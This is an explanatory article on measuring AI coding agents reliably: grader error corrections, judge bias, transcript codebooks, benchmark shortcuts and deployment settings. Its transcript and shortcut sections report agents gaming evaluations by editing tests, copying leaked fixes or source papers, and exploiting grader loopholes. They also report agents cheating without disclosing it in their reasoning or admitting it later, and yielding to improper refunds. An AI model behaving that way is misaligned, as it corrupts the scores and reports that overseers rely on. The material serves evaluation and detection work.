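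OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI didn't audit. If all 82 are impossible to pass without having seen the fix, a model that hasn't seen the fixes can't score above 83.6%. The selection also made false accepts hard to find. If a task's tests accepted almost anything, the model would have passed it in all 64 runs, and the task wouldn't have been among the 138.

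OpenAI audited the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them, which then went through two separate reviews. In one, coding agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers looked at each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of tasks are broken lies between the two.

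The reviews also disagreed about what was wrong. Weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents' figure was only 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, reports an independent audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's 30% also counts tasks with weak tests, which don't make a task unsolvable. Without those tasks, OpenAI's two figures fall to about 23% and 25%, which are closer to the audit's range.

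All three figures count broken tasks, and none gives the chance that the grader rejects a correct solution or accepts a wrong one. An agent may still pass a task with narrow tests by guessing the name the tests expect. Evaluators who want to correct a score therefore have to hand-grade some of the agent's work.

### How repetition magnifies grading errors

Suppose a grader's errors are independent from trial to trial. If it wrongly rejects 5% of correct solutions, a perfect agent's chance of passing all five of five trials is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If it wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect solutions, an agent that is always wrong has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of passing at least one of five trials.

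The result is quite different if the errors are confined to particular tasks. For example, the tests for 5% of tasks might reject every correct patch, and those for 20% might accept every wrong one.

| Agent and grader | Measure | Independent errors | Errors tied to tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent, 5% false rejects | pass@1 | 95% | 95% |
| | pass^5 | 77% | 95% |
| Always-wrong agent, 20% false accepts | pass@1 | 20% | 20% |
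| | pass@5 | 67% | 20% |

More trials don't correct pass@1 in either column. The perfect agent's score settles at 95% instead of 100%.

Real errors usually fall between these extremes. Unit tests normally give the same result each time they run on the same patch, so their errors vary only if the agent submits different patches. A judge may give different verdicts on the same patch, in which case repeated grading can help. If a judge wrongly accepts a patch 20% of the time, independently each time, taking the majority of three verdicts reduces the error rate to 10.4%.

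False accepts are especially harmful if the agent can retry until the tests pass. Suppose the agent always fixes half of the bugs and never fixes the others, and on every attempt the tests have a 5% chance of rejecting a correct patch and a 20% chance of accepting a wrong one. With one attempt per bug, 17% of the patches that pass are wrong. With up to five attempts, 40% are wrong, because almost all the extra passes come from bugs the agent can't fix.

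*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also found that, once wrong solutions were penalised, further attempts by code-writing models soon brought little benefit and eventually did harm. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so repairing a few test suites may help more than changing the number of attempts.

### Correcting the score

If evaluators know the grader's error rates, they can estimate the true success rate from the observed one. Sensitivity is the chance that a correct solution passes, or 1 minus the false-reject rate. Specificity is the chance that a wrong solution fails, or 1 minus the false-accept rate. With t as the true success rate,

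observed = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t).

The first term is the correct solutions that pass, and the second is the wrong ones that pass. Solving for t gives

t = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. For the company, it gives (0.55 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.35/0.75, or 47%. (The 46% from the hand-graded table is the same estimate before rounding the error rates.)

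The answer depends heavily on the false-accept rate:

| False-accept rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 53% |
| 20% | 47% |
| 30% | 38% |

All three are below the managers' threshold of 60%. But there were only 40 fresh tasks, so the 55% already had a margin of 12 points either way. The correction divides this by 0.75, which makes it 16. Lee and colleagues give a formula that adds the uncertainty in the error rates:

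variance of t = [variance of observed + (1 − t)² × variance of specificity + t² × variance of sensitivity] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

With the company's numbers, the margin becomes about 18 points, so the corrected interval runs from roughly 29% to 65%. The threshold is still inside that interval, but near the top.

Correcting for grader errors can raise or lower the score. These tests overstate the success rate of agents that fix fewer than 80% of the bugs and understate it for agents that fix more, because false rejects then outnumber false accepts. They also shrink the differences between agents, so a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5.

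The engineers didn't need the formula for the 400 trials they had sampled, because the hand-graded table already gave the answer. It becomes useful when they test another version of the agent and don't want to spend another 22 hours grading patches. This requires some assumptions:

- The hand grades are right. If the reviewers miss the same bugs as the tests, the corrected score is still too high.
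- The reviewers picked their sample at random from the passes and the failures.
- The error rates are the same in the new trials as in the sample. The share of correct patches may change, but the chance of a mistaken verdict on a correct or a wrong patch may not.
- Sensitivity and specificity add up to well over 1. At exactly 1, a wrong solution is as likely to pass as a correct one, and the formula divides by zero.

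An inaccurate judge requires a lot of hand-grading. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of correct ones, and passes 30% of answers overall. Even with unlimited judged answers, a confidence interval less than 10 percentage points wide requires about 200 hand-graded answers.

The formula can't recover missed defects when the judge flags none at all, because an observed defect rate of zero gives a corrected rate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that looked for defects in the work of agents handling transactions. In one batch it flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

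### When error rates differ between agents

The assumption that the grader's error rates stay the same is hardest to defend when comparing different agents. One agent's wrong patches may crash immediately, while another's may fail only in rare cases that the tests don't cover. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) confirmed on three sets of programming problems that a model's false-accept rate is correlated with its accuracy.

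Suppose a rival agent passes 52% of trials on the fresh tasks, three points fewer than the company's agent. The grader's false-accept rate for the rival is only 10%, so the rival's corrected success rate is 49%, slightly better than the company agent's 47%. If the engineers applied the company agent's 20% false-accept rate to both, the rival's estimate would fall to 43%, and the company's agent would wrongly appear to lead by four points instead of three.

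Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in exam-style questions. Two judges graded the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On the biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, barely better than chance. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. On the mathematics questions, the judges' error rates differed less between the two models, and the corrected estimates were more reliable.

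The safest approach is to hand-grade a sample from each agent. Fiedler also warns against assuming that the grader's error rate is the same for every agent just because a small sample shows no clear difference.

### Judges that favour certain systems

Anand showed that adding tasks doesn't remove a judge's bias toward certain systems. Rerunning the evaluation doesn't remove it either. If a judge passes an agent too often because the agent writes long, confident explanations, rerunning the agent produces more of those explanations, and rerunning the judge repeats the same bias.

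*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and then grade all the answers, including their own. Three different models came first, depending on which of the five did the grading. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first by its own scores but came last by the whole panel's. In resampled data, a single judge and the panel picked different winners 51% of the time.

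They recommend rotating the judges so that each grades an equal share of the answers. This costs no more than using one judge, and it reduced disagreement with the panel's winner to 20%. Rotation cancels differences in the judges' average leniency, but not a bias that all five share, because the panel's average, used as the standard of comparison, contains that bias too.

Adding judges also helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging five judges' scores cuts the error variance to 20% of one judge's if their errors are independent, but only to 60% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, no number of judges brings it below 50%. Using models from the same family is one likely source of shared errors. Anand found that judges disagreed about twice as much across families as within them, after adjusting for how they used the scale. But mixing families didn't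 reduce the number of judges needed for a reliable ranking, so using judges from different developers doesn't guarantee independent errors.

Judges can share a bias, so their agreement with people is better evidence than their agreement with each other. Even so, a single agreement percentage can mislead. If 90% of an agent's patches are correct, a judge that passes every patch agrees with the human graders 90% of the time, even though its false-accept rate is 100%.

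KR-20, a reliability statistic that needs no human grades, measures how consistently the items on a checklist separate good answers from bad ones. In the tests reported in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), it depended mostly on the set of answers rather than on how often the judge was wrong. When Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten-item checklists, its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.522, and the correct verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.523. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

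Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones showed that its scores were too generous. It accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that were missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so whoever maintains the checklist could start by reviewing those five.

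## Reading transcripts to see how scores were earned

The company's engineers graded patches by hand and found that about 20% of the agent's passes don't fix the bug. This didn't tell them whether the agent worked out the fixes in the other 80% itself or copied some of them from a leftover file. The patch would be the same either way, but the transcript usually shows which happened.

Failing scores hide just as much about what an agent did. Kirgis and colleagues compare a coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting a whole branch of the project. Both score zero, but only the second is dangerous to deploy. Other failures have little to do with the agent's ability. In one cybersecurity evaluation they cite, installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%.

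Evaluators can rarely read every transcript. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) generates thousands of them in its evaluations, each up to dozens of pages long, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. The company has 1,000 transcripts, so its engineers need a plan for reading them.

### Choosing a question and writing a codebook

Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding which conclusion the transcripts are supposed to check, because that determines how much evidence is enough. "Did the agent cheat?" is too vague a starting question. If the engineers want to know whether the agent ever deletes customers' data, one confirmed case is enough to show that it does, so their search should err towards flagging too much. If they want to know what share of the passes is invalid, false alarms distort the answer as much as missed cases do.

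*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which people read transcripts before automating anything. It suggests sampling both passes and failures, as well as runs that nearly exhausted their budget, tasks with mixed results across trials, and passes that took suspiciously few steps. Someone who reads only failures will find broken tools and unclear instructions but miss any shortcut that led to a pass.

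In their worked example, a model had scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking puzzles. They read some of the low-scoring transcripts and found that the agent had declined key steps as too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these refusals but missed others that were worded differently. They therefore defined four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal, and had a language model apply them to whole transcripts.

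A set of definitions like this is a codebook, or rubric. The company's codebook for passes might look like this:

| Label | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worked out | The patch follows from the agent's own diagnosis | It reproduces the blank-password login, finds the missing check and adds it |
| Answer obtained | The patch relies on a fix or test that wouldn't come with a customer's ticket | It copies the fix from a leftover file |
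| Tests satisfied only | The patch makes the tests pass without addressing the reported problem | It handles only the exact input in the test |
| Grader fault | The grader passes work that doesn't attempt the task | An empty patch passes |
| Other | Anything else, with an explanation | The transcript breaks off before the patch |

A pass with the second, third or fourth label doesn't support the company's claim. If the agent looks up how the project's developers fixed a similar bug last year, the pass belongs under "worked out", because the agent can do the same for a customer's ticket. The "other" label is important because it captures unexpected behaviour. The engineers can then define a label for that behaviour and relabel the transcripts.

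### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a share q of all passes is invalid. The chance that n randomly chosen passes are all valid is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that is still plausible at the 95% level makes this chance equal to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If the engineers read 60 random passes and find none invalid, they can be 95% confident that at most about 5% of all passes are invalid. To lower that bound to 1%, they would need to read 300 passes and find none invalid. If they read n passes and find one invalid, the upper bound is about 4.7/n, and if they find two, it is about 6.3/n.

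The rule assumes that the passes are independent, but repeated passes on the same task usually aren't. If 60 passes come from only 20 tasks, and any shortcut in a task works every time, the engineers have in effect checked 20 cases. The bound is then about 15%, so they should spread their reading over as many tasks as possible.

It also assumes that the reader recognises every invalid pass. A reader who notices only 80% of them has to divide the bound by 0.8, which raises a 5% bound to about 6%.

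The engineers can find shortcuts faster by reading the most suspicious passes, but those passes don't represent the rest, so they can't be used to bound how common shortcuts are. The engineers also need a random sample. They can start with the transcripts of the 60 random passes they have already hand-graded from the fresh tasks.

### Letting a model screen the rest

A language model can apply the codebook to every transcript. CAISI (2025) gave three models the definitions, examples, the task context and the transcript. Each returned a confidence from 1 to 10 for every category that applied, with a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5.

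Dubois and colleagues found that screening models sometimes carry on with the task in a transcript instead of grading it, or report something that isn't in the transcript. Clear instructions and a requirement to give line references reduce both problems. Anyone who switches screening models has to validate the labels again.

People should check transcripts that the model didn't flag as well as those it did. Suppose the model screens the 220 passes on the company's fresh tasks and flags 30. The engineers read all 30 and confirm that 24 are invalid. They also read a random sample of 60 of the 190 unflagged passes and find 2 invalid ones, which suggests about 6 among the 190. That brings the total to about 30 invalid passes, or 14%, compared with 11% if they had counted only the confirmed flags. The estimate is rough, because finding 2 in 60 is compatible with up to about 22 invalid passes among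 the 190.

### The τ-bench case study

Kirgis and colleagues used transcripts to find out why 13 models did so badly on τ-bench's airline tasks, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a written policy. All 13 used the same simple scaffold. The researchers started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and on which the more capable models failed relatively more often. A strong agent that does worse than a weak one may be following the policy but failing because the answer key is wrong.

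They turned what they learned into a codebook that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to classify failed runs. A failure counted as the task's fault only if the agent had obeyed the policy and reasonably followed the customer's instructions, and a fault in the task was the best explanation. The researchers then checked the tasks by hand.

In nine of the 25 tasks they judged flawed, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Another eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and the remaining eight had errors in the database, a tool or the grading. Without these tasks, the average pass^5 was 40.0% instead of 20.8%. If the higher figure is right, the original score understated the agents' reliability by nearly half.

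The models alone would have discarded too many tasks. They caught nearly all the tasks that people had judged flawed, but GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Sonnet 33, and the researchers agreed with only 66% and 73% of those flags. Human reviewers also differed on some tasks, with a separate manual review by an Amazon team matching the researchers' verdicts on 41 of the 50.

The 40.0% may also be too high. The search concentrated on failures, so it could reveal unfairly hard tasks but not overly easy ones. Many of the tasks that an agent can pass with empty replies are probably still among the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues kept. Scores on those 25 tasks also don't show how the agents would do on repaired versions of the others.

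The transcripts also revealed differences that pass^5 had hidden. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The exact ratio is uncertain because it comes from only 13 tasks, but the difference would matter to an airline choosing between the two models.

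### Possible shortcuts and actual ones

An evaluator can look for shortcuts in a benchmark before any agent takes one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built an automated auditor to find such shortcuts. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported that an earlier audit by the same Berkeley team scored about 100% on six of eight benchmarks.

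The later audit recorded 219 flaws of eight kinds. Those that most often exposed a whole benchmark were poor separation between the agent and the grader, and graders that trusted output the agent could alter. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Reading a few passing transcripts may be enough to notice a shortcut that agents use throughout a benchmark, but finding one confined to a single task requires reading passing transcripts from that task.

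Wang and colleagues built these exploits deliberately, so the scores show what is possible, not how often agents use such exploits in ordinary runs. CAISI's own transcripts provide some evidence of how often this happens. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks with patches that satisfied the tests but wouldn't work as real fixes. CAISI found no such case for the four other models it checked. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, several models achieved the effect that the grader checked for without exploiting the intended vulnerability. Several of the 15 tasks had loopholes that more than one model found.

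Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Some models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, for example, but the grader restores the original tests before it runs them. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend counting each behaviour separately in passed and failed trials. Cheating that appears almost entirely in failed trials doesn't inflate the score, but it may be a good reason not to deploy the agent.

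Cheating attempts remain common in newer models. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat in some of its cybersecurity runs. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no successful cheating remains in the published results. A model that often tries to cheat can therefore still receive an uninflated score, provided that someone reads its transcripts.

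### Measuring what a shortcut adds

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, introduced an audit called HackDetect that separates three questions:

- **Exposure:** did the evaluation make an answer, or some control over the score, available when it shouldn't have?
- **Use:** did the agent rely on it?
- **Credit:** did the grader reward the result?

An agent that opens a hidden file but doesn't use what it finds has been exposed to a shortcut, but its score still counts. The score also counts if the agent copies leaked labels but the grader gives no credit for them. A score can be misleading even when the agent uses no shortcut. In one case, a grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

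Where possible, the audit also measures the size of the distortion:

gap = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it.

Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. The share with a misleading score ranged from zero on some benchmarks to 67.0% on Frontier Science, a set of scientific research tasks where agents mostly found the source paper and copied its solution. The 67.0% covers only passing runs, 331 of 494. Frontier Science had 960 trials in total, so the problem affected about a third of them. On AutoLab, which tests research and engineering, 24 of 36 transcripts had misleading scores. No other benchmark exceeded 21.7%.

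These rates can't be averaged into an overall rate of cheating, because for five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, they cover only transcripts that had already looked suspicious. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science transcripts, the detector was right in 29 of its 31 positive verdicts but missed 9 of the 38 cases in which the agent had transcribed the source.

The gap was between 0.447 and 1.00 in all five cases with a comparison score. These are large effects on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cases aren't representative. One is the empty submission, where the gap is 1.00 almost by definition. Another is a test that Shao and colleagues built, and two come from problems that another benchmark's developers had chosen to report. The Frontier Science gap matches the difference in average score between runs that closely followed the source paper (0.850) and the remaining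 runs (0.403). Shao and colleagues call this a same-task comparison, but runs that found the paper may have differed in other ways from runs that didn't.

The gap also applies only to runs that use the shortcut. If 5% of trials use a shortcut with a gap of 0.45, the average score rises by only about two percentage points. The five gaps shouldn't be extrapolated to whole benchmarks, and Shao and colleagues don't do so.

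The company can measure the effect directly by closing the shortcut and rerunning the affected tasks. Suppose the engineers trace their 30 invalid passes to four tasks. Those tasks had 34 passes in 40 trials (85%) before the repair and 14 in 40 (35%) after it, a drop of 50 points. Since they make up a tenth of the 40 fresh tasks, the overall pass rate falls by five points, from 55% to 50%.

The engineers should rerun all 40 trials, not just the 30 in which the agent took the shortcut. The agent may have ignored the shortcut only when its work on the bug was going well, in which case keeping those trials would make the score too high. The engineers also have to redo the correction for grader errors, because they had probably already counted some of the invalid passes as wrong patches.

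### When the scoring rule outweighs sampling error

If the company didn't rerun anything, it could score the 30 invalid passes as failures and report 47.5%, or leave them out and report 51.4%. The choice makes little difference here, but it made an enormous difference when METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested in the same type of scaffold. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

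| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The estimates under both alternative rules fall outside the interval for the standard rule, which covers sampling error but not the choice of rule. Running more trials could narrow that interval but would not settle how cheating should count.

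As with the company's looked-up fixes, counting cheating as failure probably understates what the model can do honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Excluding it left METR with no data on several especially informative long tasks, so the upper limit rose to more than a year of continuous work. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on OpenAI's scores on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend.

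METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how much a model cheats. An evaluator who adds a clear rule against a shortcut may therefore change the agent's behaviour as well as make violations easier to label.

### What transcripts leave open

A transcript records what the agent did more reliably than why. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning they produce while working. Opus 4.7, which sets its own amount of reasoning, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit to the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. A codebook should therefore rely on commands, files and patches, and treat the agent's explanation as a clue.

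AISI calls its rates lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. Wang and colleagues cite several studies in which similar detectors proved unreliable, and argue that benchmark designers should close shortcuts before the run instead of searching for them afterwards. Kirgis and colleagues reply that no designer can foresee every shortcut, and that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the task.

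The Berkeley team's repairs support both positions. On four well-designed benchmarks, repeated rounds reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. On several others, including SWE-bench Verified, a single round blocked the original exploit but left the benchmark open to new ones. Evaluators should repair what they can and still read transcripts afterwards.

Behaviour is hardest to judge when it would be welcome in deployment. Downloading a library's published fix is invalid under the company's claim, but a good engineer would do it for a customer's ticket, and the managers may later allow it. Kirgis and colleagues argue against judging only by outcomes, because an evaluation is supposed to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on the test environment may not recur.

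For this reason, the engineers should record what the agent did separately from whether it counts. A note such as "copied the fix from the library's website" stays true if the policy on what counts changes, so they can rescore the trials without rereading the transcripts.

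## Matching the scaffold, tools and budget to deployment

After the engineers closed the shortcut, the company's agent passed 50% of trials on the 40 fresh tasks. Every trial used a simple scaffold with only a terminal, a budget of 200,000 tokens, and a Linux server with plenty of memory. The product will differ in most of these respects, and more trials in the same configuration wouldn't show how much that matters.

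To find out, the engineers can list every setting in the evaluation and in deployment, mark the differences, and predict whether each one makes the score too high or too low. They can then run a small experiment on the differences that look largest. The company's list might look like this:

| Setting | Evaluation | Deployment | Likely error in the 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and tools | Terminal only; drops the oldest messages when a conversation gets long | Terminal, file editor and code search; summarises old messages | Too low |
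| Token budget | 200,000 | 1 million | Too low |
| Memory | No limit | 4 GB; the run ends if the agent exceeds it | Too high |
| Operating system | Linux | Windows, which the accounting software requires | Probably too high |
| Provider of the model | The model's developer | A cloud reseller | Too high if the reseller's service has faults |
| Internet access | None | None | None |

The predicted errors go in both directions, so the engineers can't treat 50% as a cautious estimate. The scaffold and the token budget look most important, and testing them together makes sense because they may affect each other.

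### A two-by-two experiment

Suppose the agent runs on model A and the company is also considering model B. The engineers run both models on the 40 fresh tasks in every combination of scaffold and budget, with these (invented) results:

| | 200,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scaffold | A 50%, B 42% | A 53%, B 48% |
| Product scaffold | A 52%, B 45% | A 55%, B 65% |

Model A scores higher in three of the four cells, but model B scores ten points higher in the only one that matches deployment. Model B works slowly and needs long conversations. In the evaluation scaffold, it loses its early findings as the conversation grows, so it wastes most of the extra tokens. With 200,000 tokens, conversations rarely get long enough for the product scaffold's summaries to help.

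Changing one setting at a time would not have revealed this. Model B gains 3 points from the product scaffold alone and 6 from the larger budget alone. Adding those gains to its 42% gives a predicted score of 51%, which is below model A's 55%. Changing both settings actually raises model B's score by 23 points, to 65%.

With three trials per task, the experiment takes 960 trials, about as many as the company's original evaluation. If results vary across tasks as much as before, and the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the gap between the models in one cell has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so model B's ten-point lead could be luck. The effect of a setting on one model is easier to measure, because mostly the same tasks are hard for it in both configurations. If the model's results in the two configurations have a correlation of 0.8, the margin is about 8 points,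 so model B's 23-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The engineers now know which configuration to use for choosing a model and can spend the rest of their budget on more tasks in that cell.

### Scaffold and tools

Scaffolds differ in their instructions, their tools and the format for calling those tools. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changes GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for another open model on GPQA-Diamond, its average score ranged only from 74% to 80%, and with 198 questions those differences weren't statistically significant.

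Epoch considers a standard scaffold good enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for measuring what the best current systems can do. Tailoring a scaffold to each model raises scores, but the developer may tune the scaffold to the benchmark. The company's choice is simpler because it should test the scaffold it will ship.

Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of two scaffolds and two graders on ComtradeBench, the data-collection benchmark on which every model tied in the original scaffold. Seven models attempted one task, removing duplicate records, five times in each scaffold, and both graders scored every attempt. The new scaffold, which let the models make the decisions themselves, wasn't enough without the new grader, because the original grader gave GPT-5 0.768 for perfect records and Llama 3.3 70B 0.523 for submissions with nothing correct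 in them.

The new scaffold isn't right for every purpose either, because it also required the models to write out the entire cleaned data set. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when the scaffold handled the writing, but scored zero when it had to do everything. That zero is a poor predictor of how Llama would perform in a product that writes the file for it.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Changing only the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But each model tried only 15 tasks in each scaffold, once per task, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant. The result is a good reason to test other scaffolds, but it can't be used to estimate how much they matter.

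### What the model remembers: two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. Scores depend on whether the player finishes and on how few moves it needs compared with people. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was scoring surprisingly poorly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the benchmark's harness, which also serves as the scaffold.

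The model wrote private reasoning before each move, but the harness discarded it, so the model had to interpret the game again every time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, as it does in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

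When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, the benchmark's organisers tested it both ways and published the results on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not fully public:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

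The standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the visible notes it keeps. Astra's best score with this harness, 62.7%, is the right one for comparing it with other companies' models. The Provider Adapter harness preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations. Astra's best score with it, 99.9%, shows how well the model plays with the memory features OpenAI built for it. The two scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. When effort is held equal, changing the harness changes the score by 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 points at the high setting.

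The adapter's results are more relevant to customers whose software uses those memory features, and the standard harness's results are more relevant to customers whose software discards the reasoning, but neither score predicts performance on bug fixing.

Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. That is still an improvement of about 55 percentage points, but the reported gap was 37 points too wide.

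### Token limits, memory and time

A token limit lowers scores most for models that use many tokens per task. The company's engineers can calculate the largest possible effect without running more trials. Suppose 60 of the 200 failed trials on the fresh tasks ended because the agent ran out of tokens. If a larger budget turned all 60 into passes, the pass rate would rise by 60/400, or 15 percentage points. This maximum assumes that the agent isn't told its budget, because an agent that is told may plan its work differently when it has more tokens.

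Memory limits can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 at six levels of machine resources with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. At the strictest level, the system shut down a trial as soon as it exceeded the resources the benchmark recommends for the task. Removing the limits raised the score by 6 points (p < 0.01).

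Tripling the recommended resources reduced infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but hardly changed the score (p = 0.40), because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, infrastructure failures fell by only another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost 4, because the agents were now solving tasks with methods that need a lot of memory.

On one statistics task, some models begin by installing many data-science packages. If memory is limited, the trial ends before they write any solution code. Other models do the mathematics with Python's standard library and need far less memory. A tight limit therefore favours economical models, while a generous one helps models that can use more resources.

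The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten trials each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic tested this thoroughly only on its own models, though it saw signs of the same pattern in others.

For public benchmarks, Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and ending the trial if it reaches a higher ceiling. The two levels should be close enough that their scores differ only by noise. On Terminal-Bench, this put the ceiling at about three times the recommended amount. But a company whose product stops at 4 GB should use the same limit in its evaluation. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of under 3 points unless the configurations match.

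Its engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though they didn't measure this formally. Ten trials run in the same hour share that hour's conditions, so it is better to spread them over several days.

Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from an evaluation. Epoch notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of such problems. A score of 70% on those 477 tasks could be anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full 500, depending on how the model would have done on the missing 23.

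### Operating system and working directory

Microsoft ran the same prompts on Linux and Windows with four models (*The hidden variables in your agent eval*, July 2026). For the same job, several models chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. One switched completely from Python to .NET and wrote an entirely different application. The operating system had this effect when the prompt left the choice of technology open, but a specific enough prompt overrode it.

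The operating system also determines which command language the agent uses, normally bash on Linux and PowerShell on Windows. Models have seen far more bash in training, and Microsoft finds that they write it more fluently and recover from errors more reliably when using it.

Microsoft's comparison shows that behaviour can change between the two systems, but it gives no scores to show how much performance differs. The choice of technology hardly matters for the company, because a bug report comes with existing code. The command language could matter a good deal, since the agent has to run tests and read their output on every ticket. Running a few dozen tasks on both systems would show whether the difference is large.

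Even a folder's name can affect the result. Microsoft's evaluators tested whether an agent would choose the company's Azure cloud service unprompted, but they used an account called "azureuser". The agent chose Azure, and they couldn't tell whether the name had influenced it. They also saw agents skip authentication and simplify error handling in folders with names like "test" or "poc" (proof of concept). The company's engineers should therefore use neutral folder names, or the ones the product will use.

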